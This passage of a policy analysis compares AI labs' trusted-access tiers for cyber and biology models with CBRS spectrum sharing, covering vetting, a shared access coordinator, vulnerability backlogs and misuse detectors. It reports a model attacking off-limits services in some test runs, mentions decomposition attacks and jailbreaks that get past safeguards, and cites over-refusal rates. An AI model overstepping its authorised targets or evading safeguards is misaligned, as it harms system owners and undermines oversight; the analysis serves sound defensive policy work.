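Other proposals grade the tools themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that the controls on each tool match that tool's risk. Toh and Jain's MAIAM proposal grades AI systems in general. It has three tiers and assigns each system the highest tier it reaches on any of four scales.

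If a developer offered a frontier model to schools, the model's declared purpose, education, would put it in tier 1, but its capability would put it in tier 3. Its overall tier would be 3, so only vetted organizations could use it. Toh and Jain intend this result, because otherwise a developer could get looser rules by describing a powerful system as a teaching aid. They would give the schools a smaller open-weight model instead.

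The scheme gives vetted organizations access according to need, responsibility and the consequences of misuse, but it does not rank them. A hospital's security team and a freelance researcher might both qualify or both fail, and neither would have priority over the other.

### How the AI tiers differ from CBRS tiers

The two sets of tiers line up fairly well on paper. People who use a general model under standard safeguards resemble General Authorized Access (GAA) users, Defense and Blue customers resemble Priority Access License (PAL) holders, and the few organizations with Specialized Access are at the top. The resemblance ends with simultaneous use, because a PAL holder can displace a GAA user from a channel, but a Red Team customer has no such right against a Defense customer, since both can use the same model at once. Computing power is limited too, but a developer can add more, while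 the 3.5 GHz band will always have 15 channels.

The equipment classes of CBRS match trusted access more closely than its three tiers do, so an AI scheme based on CBRS might borrow more from the classes. A user in either lower tier may run a powerful Category B station after meeting stricter conditions than a Category A station requires, much as a user who submits to more checks gets a stronger AI model.

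Money also plays a different role in access to AI models than it does in CBRS. The FCC can auction PALs because a rich company's transmitter is no more dangerous to radar than anyone else's, and a high bid suggests that the bidder will put the channel to good use. A high bid for an AI model that can break into banks doesn't suggest that the bidder will use it well. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

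Anthropic has no fixed number of seats to share out, so its limits of 75 and 25 users are probably meant to reduce the number of accounts that someone could steal or abuse. On its developer platform, an organization that exceeds its limit loses special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

### The two meanings of "incumbent"

In CBRS, the Navy is an *incumbent* with first claim to the frequencies. Because it is also the party that interference would hurt, this priority protects it. Most potential victims of AI misuse are not the people using the model, so priority access would not protect them in the same way. For example, a patient whose medical records a thief could steal would gain nothing from a high rank in an access program that the patient will never join.

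Anthropic has tried to reach such people through the organizations they depend on. Project Glasswing, the defensive program it began in April with Claude Mythos Preview, is for makers and operators of important software. When the company added about 150 organizations in June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic admits partners to protect those people, but they have to rely on the partners to act on what the model finds.

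People outside the program also have to hear about the flaws. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that large US banks with access to the model found many weaknesses, and that community and regional banks without access received some of these findings. Anthropic's rules had at first required partners to keep findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) quotes the congressman Josh Gottheimer, who argued that no contract should stop an organization from "warning others" about urgent risks, and Anthropic relaxed the rule that spring. Other CBRS users can protect a radar without warning it, by stopping their transmissions, but a bank has to learn about a flaw and then repair it.

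The rules for security work also protect the owner of the system being tested, though this protected party is not a tier. Both companies require testers to have authorization for the systems they attack, so an owner can refuse any customer, including a Specialized one. This resembles a Dynamic Protection Area, where both PAL and GAA users must avoid interfering with radar.

OpenAI has also tried to make the model respect these limits. Riley describes a test in which GPT-6 Cyber had a difficult task, and the services around its target were easy to hack but off limits. The model attacked an off-limits service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and never did so after OpenAI added safety instructions. The result is encouraging about models that stray from their task, but it doesn't address users who lie about owning the target.

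Biology has no equivalent of the owner's permission, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone an engineered pathogen might infect. OpenAI therefore has to judge the purpose of the research and the institution behind it.

The US government is the closest thing to a first-ranked user of AI. R&D World (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This arrangement is voluntary and the head start is temporary, whereas the Navy's priority over newcomers in the CBRS band is permanent. Early access also protects the public only if officials use the time to find problems and get them fixed.

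### The race to find software flaws

Attackers and defenders compete for a scarce resource, the software flaws that nobody has found yet. If a program's developers find and repair a flaw first, an attacker who looks later won't find it. If an attacker finds it first, the break-in may happen before anyone else knows the flaw exists. On this view, early access for defenders is a real priority right, even though one user's query doesn't displace another's. OpenAI makes a similar argument, that defenders need its models to fix flaws before attackers abuse them.

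There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In 18 cases, the flaw had a patch before Anthropic reported it, presumably because someone else had found it. Garrity expects this to happen more often as unreported findings age.

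But a defender who finds a flaw first doesn't use it up the way a radio user occupies a channel. An attacker can still exploit the same flaw until somebody writes a fix and users install it. As OpenAI puts it, "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." The value of a head start therefore depends on how many fixes users install before it ends.

Project Glasswing offers the best public evidence on this point. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners and extended access to more than 40 other organizations. By the first progress report in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older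 Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity.

Mozilla could act quickly because it was repairing its own product. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and repairs there have been much slower. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the company's May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the November figures.

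| Flaws in open-source projects | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, assuming no new reports arrived.

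In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it withheld. Anthropic had already given reasons for both. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and many of the reports were only weeks old.

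The age of the reports no longer explains the backlog. Even if all 629 patches in November were for flaws reported by May 22, about three-fifths of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. But some of the remaining reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sends many reports without checking them first, sometimes because maintainers ask it to, and a few of these will be false alarms. It also admits that it may miss fixes that developers don't announce.

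Someone has to check and report a flaw before a maintainer can patch it. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers through this process, along with 3,225 that Anthropic reported directly. The company blames limited human capacity for the delay in reporting confirmed flaws.

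The severity ratings may be too high. Garrity found that Claude put 91.5% of the findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers in the two highest classes, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the detailed ledger showed 202, so the totals deserve some caution.

Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 flaws in its partners' own software have been fixed. The share may be higher than for the open-source flaws, since companies like Mozilla can patch their own code without waiting for volunteers. But a patch doesn't protect users who never install it, and nobody has shown how many attacks the program prevented. In June, Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027. At the current pace, most of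 the reported open-source flaws would still be unpatched then.

Defenders can have a priority right, but it is temporary and most valuable to whoever can repair the software. Anthropic partly followed this logic when it chose its early partners, favoring organizations whose code many others depend on. In October, it announced that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, a tier meant for testing critical systems with the riskiest techniques. The members kept their access, but Glasswing, the program that had come closest to ranking users by the strength of their claim, became part of a system that ranks them by trust.

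The argument for giving defenders early access so they can get ahead of attackers is weaker in biology. A vaccine maker with early access might prepare for a known threat, but it can't remove a weakness in the human immune system the way a programmer removes a bug.

### Four users who are hard to place

A small town's water utility with no security staff could probably get into both programs. Anthropic would put it in Defense Access, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months for critical infrastructure operators, local governments, community banks and others. But access to a stronger model will not help much if nobody at the utility can tell whether a reported flaw is real or can safely change the software that runs the pumps.

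The utility might do better to hire a security firm. Anthropic allows this as a *managed service*, but the firm needs separate approval. The firm's staff use the model, and the customer sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI does not let Daybreak users serve outside customers, but it runs a separate partner program for security companies. A utility that hires a firm gets the protection without belonging to any tier, much as a satellite ground station's operator leaves the interference calculations to a Spectrum Access System.

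Independent researchers have the opposite problem. They are highly skilled, but individuals can apply only for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Defense Access lets a researcher check whether a suspected flaw is real, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access. The two tasks overlap because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to show that it is real. OpenAI's refusal test suggests that Daybreak Blue would help little with the exploit.

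If two such researchers founded a testing company, it could apply for Red Team Access after a year with the right certificates and evidence of past work, even if the researchers' skills and intentions hadn't changed. Anthropic has some reason to prefer organizations, since it can require them to check employees' backgrounds and control their devices. Still, this ranking depends heavily on a user's institution, whereas in CBRS a hobbyist with a certified base station has the same GAA rights as a national phone company.

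Intelligence agencies often have two jobs, securing their own country's networks and breaking into other people's. Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams, provided that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A foreign ministry will not approve a break-in to its own network, so the published rules allow the agency's defensive work but exclude its spying. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the spies can also use any flaw the defenders find for as long as the agency keeps it secret.

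If an AI access system copied CBRS and put national security first, this agency would rank highest. Its secrecy could then leave everyone who uses the flawed software exposed, which would work against the people the system is supposed to protect. Under CBRS, a phone company near Norfolk may lose a channel to Navy radar for a few hours, but the radar does not make the company's network easier to attack.

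The last case is the volunteer who maintains popular open-source software and never applies for access. This person perhaps has the strongest claim to it, as one of the few people who can accept a repair into the official version. Instead, the volunteer receives the reports that other people produce with their access. Garrity recounts the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of the five flaws Claude Mythos reported in curl, only one proved to be a real vulnerability, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

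A higher tier would not give such a volunteer more time. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The company has since said that it will shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them. When it launched Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

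## A central database of permissions to use AI capabilities

Each AI company keeps its own register of approved users and consults it only for its own models. A security firm that Anthropic has approved to write exploits must apply to OpenAI from scratch. Premise 2, that every use passes through a coordinator that can refuse it, therefore holds within each company but not across the industry. CBRS also has several competing databases, but their operators exchange records every night and enforce the same federal rules.

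Approval may not cover a customer's whole business. Anthropic treats a customer's Claude account and developer account as separate organizations, and each has to apply. OpenAI accepts one application for both its developer platform and ChatGPT.

### How a company attaches permission to a request

An individual who applies to Anthropic's program shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Testing firms that want Red Team Access also need evidence of competence, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, like a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

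Banks call this kind of vetting *know your customer* (KYC). *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes the international standard, which requires a bank to verify its clients' identities, find out who ultimately owns a client company, and understand the purpose of the relationship. Anthropic's published checklist covers identity and purpose but doesn't mention owners. A front company with genuine papers might therefore pass, unless the reviewers check ownership anyway.

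For most business customers, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to a particular workspace, project or group of employees. Everyone else in the company keeps the standard safeguards. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also turn on a setting that is off by default. A program that calls one of OpenAI's Cyber models directly must name the access level in its request, and the server checks whether the project has that level.

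The server must also verify that the request comes from the approved customer. Programs often identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic limits these keys to seven days in Defense Access workspaces and will ban them there from December 15, 2026. On its developer platform, customers in the two higher tiers must already turn them off. Anthropic recommends *workload identity federation* instead, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a temporary credential.

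People can lose their passwords to fake login pages, so the higher tiers require a login method that resists this, such as a physical security key. OpenAI includes these keys in its eligibility checks for individuals. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts requests only from approved IP addresses.

Software can enforce some of these conditions. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Anthropic asks customers to attest that they meet other conditions, such as background checks on employees.

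Both companies also want records of what approved users do. Anthropic normally retains their data to investigate misuse, although some customers have an exemption for internal work. The company is preparing a service that will let eligible organizations keep the data in storage they control. OpenAI's approval does not exempt customers from data retention. Customers with a separate exemption must set up a private form of safety processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

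The limits on serving outside customers also rule out simply reselling access. OpenAI allows Daybreak in a security company's products only through a partner program, which it expanded in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Anthropic does not yet approve any product whose customers can prompt the model themselves. CBRS rules are looser, since a SAS registers base stations but not the phones they control. With AI, a reseller's customers could ask the model for anything in the reseller's tier, and the developer would know only the reseller's identity.

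### Proposals for matching users to capabilities

A Red Team customer gets looser safeguards for a whole field of security work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes dividing sensitive knowledge into much narrower categories, each with its own check. One example is the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine developer needs the answer, but so does someone trying to alter a virus to escape immunity. Under this scheme, basic biology would be open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing would require proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

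As the model starts to respond, the system would categorize the answer, rather than the user's question, and look up the user's credentials in the company's database. If the user lacks the credential required for that category, the system would stop the answer and show the user which check would unlock it. When the category is uncertain, the system could log the exchange for review instead of refusing.

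Ambiguous requests would need verification by default because of *decomposition attacks*, in which someone splits a forbidden request into a series of innocent-looking questions. The attacker would then need real credentials, not just clever wording.

Sorting the output reliably is the hard part. A developer could train a separate model for each category, so that unauthorized users never reach a model with that category's knowledge, but this might require dozens of models. Wybitul also suggests confining each sensitive subject to its own module within one model. An attacker who suppressed the module to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it, but this idea is untested. Separate classifiers are available now, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit that difference.

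Wybitul's figures suggest the checks would be cheap and affect few queries. Commercial identity verification costs less than $2 per user. Even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of classifiers refuses by mistake. The burden would fall mostly on biologists, but they would have to pass each check only once. If developers asked for verification only where they now refuse outright, nobody would be worse off than today.

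This last argument depends on the checks stopping nearly all malicious users, which nobody has tested. The checks also verify identity much better than intent, since a virologist with a valid biosafety certificate can still have bad intentions.

NTI's framework for biological tools has four risk levels. A tool may belong in a higher level if its developers trained it on new laboratory data, it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or it works across many organisms.

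| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
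| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, hosting a tool relaxes the requirement by one step, because the host keeps control of the model, as in Shevlane's structured access.

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution. Establishing a reason takes more work, and the host might hold a video call or check a government ID, then look for publications or a company with a relevant mission. To verify a specific project, it would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. These checks come closer to verifying purpose than Wybitul's certificates do, because someone other than the applicant has to confirm it.

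NTI borrowed much of this from companies that make DNA to order, which are stricter with their riskiest orders and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature. NTI also recognizes that small laboratories may struggle to maintain such checks. Several experts it interviewed worried that the criteria would favor researchers at rich, established institutions. A shared coordinator could take over the paperwork, but if it applied one rigid standard, a researcher it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply.

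*Differential access* is a broader strategy for giving defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote weaker capabilities to as many defenders as possible, limit stronger ones to verified users, and deny the most dangerous to almost everyone. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government should organize this access for its own agencies, their contractors and critical infrastructure. Agencies would identify the security work that most needs AI, and White House offices would negotiate access agreements with the developers. The agreements would also cover smaller models, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run.

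Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the government has threat intelligence that developers lack. Their plan would secure access at several companies at once, but it has no shared register to check individual requests or relay suspensions to the companies.

The government may already influence who gets access to frontier AI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a report in July 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists needed government approval. A White House official replied that companies' participation was voluntary. The June order behind the arrangement gives no criteria for choosing partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Even if the report is right, a list of approved companies falls far short of a SAS.

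*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a scheme for computing power that is closer to a central database. Cloud companies would log large-scale computing under verified identities, check those identities against global watchlists, and refuse unverified customers who want more than a set amount of computing power.

### An AI access coordinator on the SAS pattern

A coordinator for AI could take users through steps like those a base station goes through with a SAS. A user would register once, either with the coordinator or with a checker it trusts. The record would contain the user's verified identity and qualifications, the hardware keys of named staff, and an expiry date for each piece of evidence.

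*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes reusable identity records of this kind for people, companies and machines. It treats a machine as a technical actor whose legal accountability comes from someone else. This distinction would be useful because AI agents working for a company may send most of its requests.

The user would then request a grant for a specific job. The request would specify the capability, staff, target and dates, much as a base station's request specifies a channel and a power level at one location. Developers would first have to agree on common definitions, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers do not cover exactly the same work. Narrow categories like Wybitul's might be a starting point.

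If the coordinator approved the grant, it would issue a token, a short, digitally signed message that the user's software would attach to each request. The developer's server could verify the signature and read what the token allows without seeing the user's application for the grant. The radio-sharing prototype in *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* uses similar tokens. They give permission for a limited time, and the prototype's enforcement software can suspend or revoke them.

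Tokens would expire after perhaps 15 minutes, and the user's software would have to check in for a new one, much as a CBRS base station sends regular heartbeat requests. Ten thousand users working around the clock would generate about 11 check-ins per second, which an ordinary web service could handle. The coordinator would suspend a user by no longer renewing their tokens. Within 15 minutes, every participating developer would refuse that user's restricted requests, although ordinary use of the models could continue.

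Expiring tokens would also recreate the problem that Federated Wireless faced in Guam. If the coordinator went offline, all its users would lose their special access, including a hospital team responding to a network intrusion. Tokens for defensive work could last longer during an outage, while those for writing exploits expire on time.

Getting the developers' servers to follow the coordinator's instructions would be technically easier than controlling radios. SASs direct hundreds of thousands of transmitters that other people own and might tamper with. An AI coordinator would need a much smaller number of companies to cooperate, and their servers already handle every request to the models they host. But a company that stayed out could serve everyone the others refused, so the coordinator would need to persuade or compel all of them to join.

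### A two-week penetration test

Suppose a small firm has a contract to test a hospital's network from January 11 to January 24, 2027. It wants a model to write exploits for the flaws it finds, to show the hospital which ones are serious. Its request to the coordinator might look like this.

| Field | Entry | How the coordinator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Two named testers at the firm | ID documents, business register, hardware key at login |
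| Period | January 11–24, 2027 | Its own clock |
| Capability | Writing exploits | The developer's choice of model and its classifiers |
| Origin | The firm's office network | IP address of each request |
| Target | 256 internet addresses at the hospital | Public address registry, plus any connections the model makes |
| Authorization | Letter from the hospital's head of IT | Attestation, unless the hospital confirms it |
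| Purpose | Find flaws and report them to the hospital | Attestation |

A SAS authorizes transmissions based on location, power and frequency. The installer supplies much of this information, but all three describe a physical signal, so an inspector with a suitable receiver can detect a station that transmits from the wrong place or with too much power. The SAS does not consider the purpose of a transmission, because a hospital's phone calls and a teenager's video game cause the same interference at the same power.

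The testers' identities and the dates are about as easy to verify. So is the origin of the requests if the testers stay in the office, but they may need to work at the hospital or from rented servers.

The target is harder to check. A registry can show who holds the addresses, and if the model runs the test itself, the developer can see which machines it contacts. But if the testers instead paste in some of the hospital's software and ask for an exploit, the developer can't tell from the request where they intend to use it. The exploit might also work at every other hospital that runs the same software.

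Anthropic relies on red teams to confirm that their tests are authorized. A coordinator could make authorization more reliable by asking the hospital directly. Companies that issue security certificates for websites use a similar method. They ask the applicant to place a code on the site, which only someone who controls the site should be able to do. A hospital could publish a code that named the testing firm and the dates.

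This would stop a thief who invented the contract, unless the thief had already broken into the hospital's website. It would not settle every question of authority, since the hospital may have no right to approve an attack on the cloud company that stores its patient records.

The coordinator would still have to take the firm's word about its purpose. A tester could fulfill the contract and also sell one of the flaws. Export controls have the same weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that exporters ask chip buyers about their intended use and have them attest that it does not involve the military or weapons of mass destruction. A false attestation can at least make a buyer easier to punish. In the hospital case, an attestation would also give the developer a stated purpose to compare with the testers' requests.

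Short contracts leave little time for checks. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but currently takes longer, so a review that began on January 11 might not finish before this contract ends. A coordinator would have to vet the firm beforehand and approve each contract almost automatically. The advantage is that the permission would end with the job. Anthropic currently approves a testing firm's service as a whole, so the firm does not need new approval for each client.

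### Shared bans and shared mistakes

The most obvious benefit of a coordinator is that a user banned by one developer could not just move to another. Developers already exchange some warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement among the industry group's members to share information about threats, including possible attackers and *jailbreaks* (ways around a model's safeguards). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies, "where appropriate", about the misuse it had stopped. But each recipient of a warning must still find the person among its own users and decide what to do.

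A shared ban would work only if people found it hard to return under another name. For companies, that means checking who owns them, as banks do. The ban might also miss most offenders. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic chose unusual cases for the report, so it is a poor guide to misuse in general. But if most offenders use ordinary accounts, a coordinator that registered only people with special permissions would have no record of them. To cover them, it would have to register everyone who uses a chatbot.

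A central database is more certain to reduce repeated vetting. A testing firm would prove its qualifications once, and a small developer could rely on the result instead of hiring its own reviewers. An independent coordinator would also spare developers the awkward job of vetting their competitors. Developers may disagree about how much proof is enough, but they could share the verified facts and set their own thresholds.

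A central database would create a privacy risk, because the coordinator would know which firm was testing which hospital and when, and an attacker could use that information. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks even within one company. The coordinator could reduce the risk by never receiving the requests themselves and by putting a number in each token instead of a name, so that the developer wouldn't see who was making them. In practice this separation would be imperfect, because the developer usually knows who pays the bill. The coordinator could also delete the details of a contract soon after it ended, much as Part 96 limits what SAS operators may keep about the movements of federal systems.

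Thieves would have a strong reason to attack the coordinator. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt already warn that restricting powerful models to selected defenders makes those defenders' access a valuable target, and that security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. Someone who stole the coordinator's signing key could forge tokens for all the developers, whereas a break-in at OpenAI's register today does not give access to Anthropic's models. The best protection might be for each developer to keep its own login in addition to the token check, so that a thief with a forged token would also need a real customer's account.

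A central database would also spread mistakes between developers. OpenAI recently removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access while correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologized and told people to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user describes losing access after more than a month, following the instructions, and then being told that the new check had failed or the account was ineligible. This is one person's account, but it shows how an administrative error can lead to lasting exclusion. With a central database, the same user might have lost access at every developer.

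Automatic sharing would make wrongful suspensions much more serious. Suppose three developers each wrongly suspend 0.5% of the same 10,000 honest users in a year, independently of one another. About 149 people would lose access to at least one developer, but almost all of them could still use the other two. If every suspension applied everywhere, all 149 would lose access to all three.

The coordinator could limit the damage by ending automatic suspensions after a few days unless a person reviewed the evidence and confirmed them. It could also distinguish expired paperwork from suspected abuse, so a failed ID check at one developer didn't trigger a ban at the rest. These precautions would give some real offenders a second chance, but without them a false alarm could put a small testing firm out of business.

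Competition law is perhaps the most serious obstacle to a coordinator that the industry sets up on its own. If rival developers agree not to serve a customer, courts may treat this as an illegal boycott, particularly if the customer competes with them. Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, points out that selective access already distorts competition when only some companies in a sector receive it and the criteria are vague. It favors standardized access frameworks, which would make arbitrary choices easier to spot.

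The Frontier Model Forum says its information exchange complies with antitrust law, but its members share information about threats, which is easier to defend than jointly deciding to cut someone off. A coordinator could likewise report that a user had failed a check and let each developer decide how to respond. That would be legally safer, but it would lose the immediate suspension across all developers that made the SAS attractive as a model. SAS operators can act together because the FCC's rules require it, and AI developers would probably need a similar law before they could safely do the same.

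## Detecting a radar and detecting a misuser

Premise 3 is that the system can detect a conflict in time. A CBRS sensor listens for naval radar, the signal that the rules protect. The radar is distinctive, and the Navy has no reason to disguise it, because a radar that the sensor misses gets no protection. An AI company has to look for misusers instead, and they try to go unnoticed. Their requests can look just like those of people defending the systems that the misusers want to attack.

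Radar also stays the same when a sensor detects it, so an algorithm trained on old recordings should keep working. But attackers change their behavior when a company starts blocking them, so a misuse detector that works well this month may do worse next month.

### How AI companies look for misuse

The fastest method is to check each request and answer with classifiers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the model's safety report, describes two tiers of checks. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the more capable versions of the model, OpenAI also monitors activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. If the monitor predicts harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate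 check determines whether to block it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a similar design. Its classifier evaluates an answer together with the question, because either one can look harmless alone. A first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. In one version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to another check, not a refusal.

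Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was ordinary, but together they showed an effort to evade European trade controls.

Companies therefore also review accounts over time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says an account that reaches a certain risk level may get an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. It calls this enforcement "a coarse tool" because the same monitors may flag valuable defensive work.

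Anthropic also learns of misuse through outside tips. It removed an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic can see people prepare an influence campaign on Claude, but it depends on others to see what happens after they publish the material.

### Measured error rates

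A detector can err by flagging an honest request (a false alarm) or overlooking a malicious one (a miss). Companies have published some figures for both.

| Detector | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Ordinary traffic | Refused 0.38% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | General chemistry questions | Wrongly flagged 1.5% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Expert-level chemistry questions | Wrongly flagged 26% |
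| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | Ordinary traffic | Flagged 0.05% |
| OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 | Difficult biology cases | Missed 5.2% |
| OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 | Difficult cybersecurity cases | Missed 19.4% |

The figures for ordinary traffic include any malicious requests that the classifiers caught, so the actual false-alarm rates were slightly lower. Anthropic's rate fell by a factor of more than seven between the two versions. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the new version, no tester found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

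The chemistry results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) show that a classifier can heavily burden specialists even when its average false-positive rate is low. Few people ask expert-level chemistry questions, so wrongly flagging a quarter of them adds little to the average. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the problem will shrink as classifiers improve.

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult test cases, so its monitors probably miss a smaller share of everyday misuse than of the test cases. But a fixed set of test cases doesn't adapt to the monitors as an attacker would. The UK government's AI Security Institute found ways around GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see more of the system than a real attacker could, and OpenAI worked to fix each weakness they reported, but the institute expected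 further testing to find similar ones.

The model's own refusals also involve mistakes, at rates that have varied widely between models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of harmless requests in advanced biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 2.2%. The share of unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra. At least on these tests, the small rise in mistaken refusals looks like a good trade for fewer unsafe responses.

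### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The general formula is

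P = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

where P is the share of alarms that are right, s is the share of requests that are malicious (the *base rate*), r is the share of malicious requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags.

Detecting radar is much easier because radar is common where the sensors operate. The naval radar that NIST studied occupied a channel about 29% of the time, so if a radar detector had the same error rates as the AI detector, 97.5% of its alarms would be correct. The table compares these cases and adds a vetted group in which only 1 request in 100,000 is malicious. The detection rate is assumed to be 95% in every row.

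| Case, per million checks | Real cases | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar near a naval base, 1% wrongly flagged | 290,000 | 275,500 | 7,100 | 97.5% |
| General AI users, 1% wrongly flagged | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| General AI users, 0.05% wrongly flagged | 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Vetted AI users, 1% wrongly flagged | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% |
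| Vetted AI users, 0.05% wrongly flagged | 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching more malicious requests. If a detector caught all 100 malicious requests from general users but still flagged 1% of honest ones, only 0.99% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, about what Anthropic's newer classifiers achieve, would raise that share to 16%.

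The true base rate of misuse isn't public. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis included only cases with enough detail to study, so the count doesn't measure how common misuse is. If misuse is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the alarms are even less reliable than in the table.

Nobody could review this many alarms by hand for long. At five minutes each, the 10,094 alarms from general users would take about 840 hours to review, and a large AI company handles far more than a million requests.

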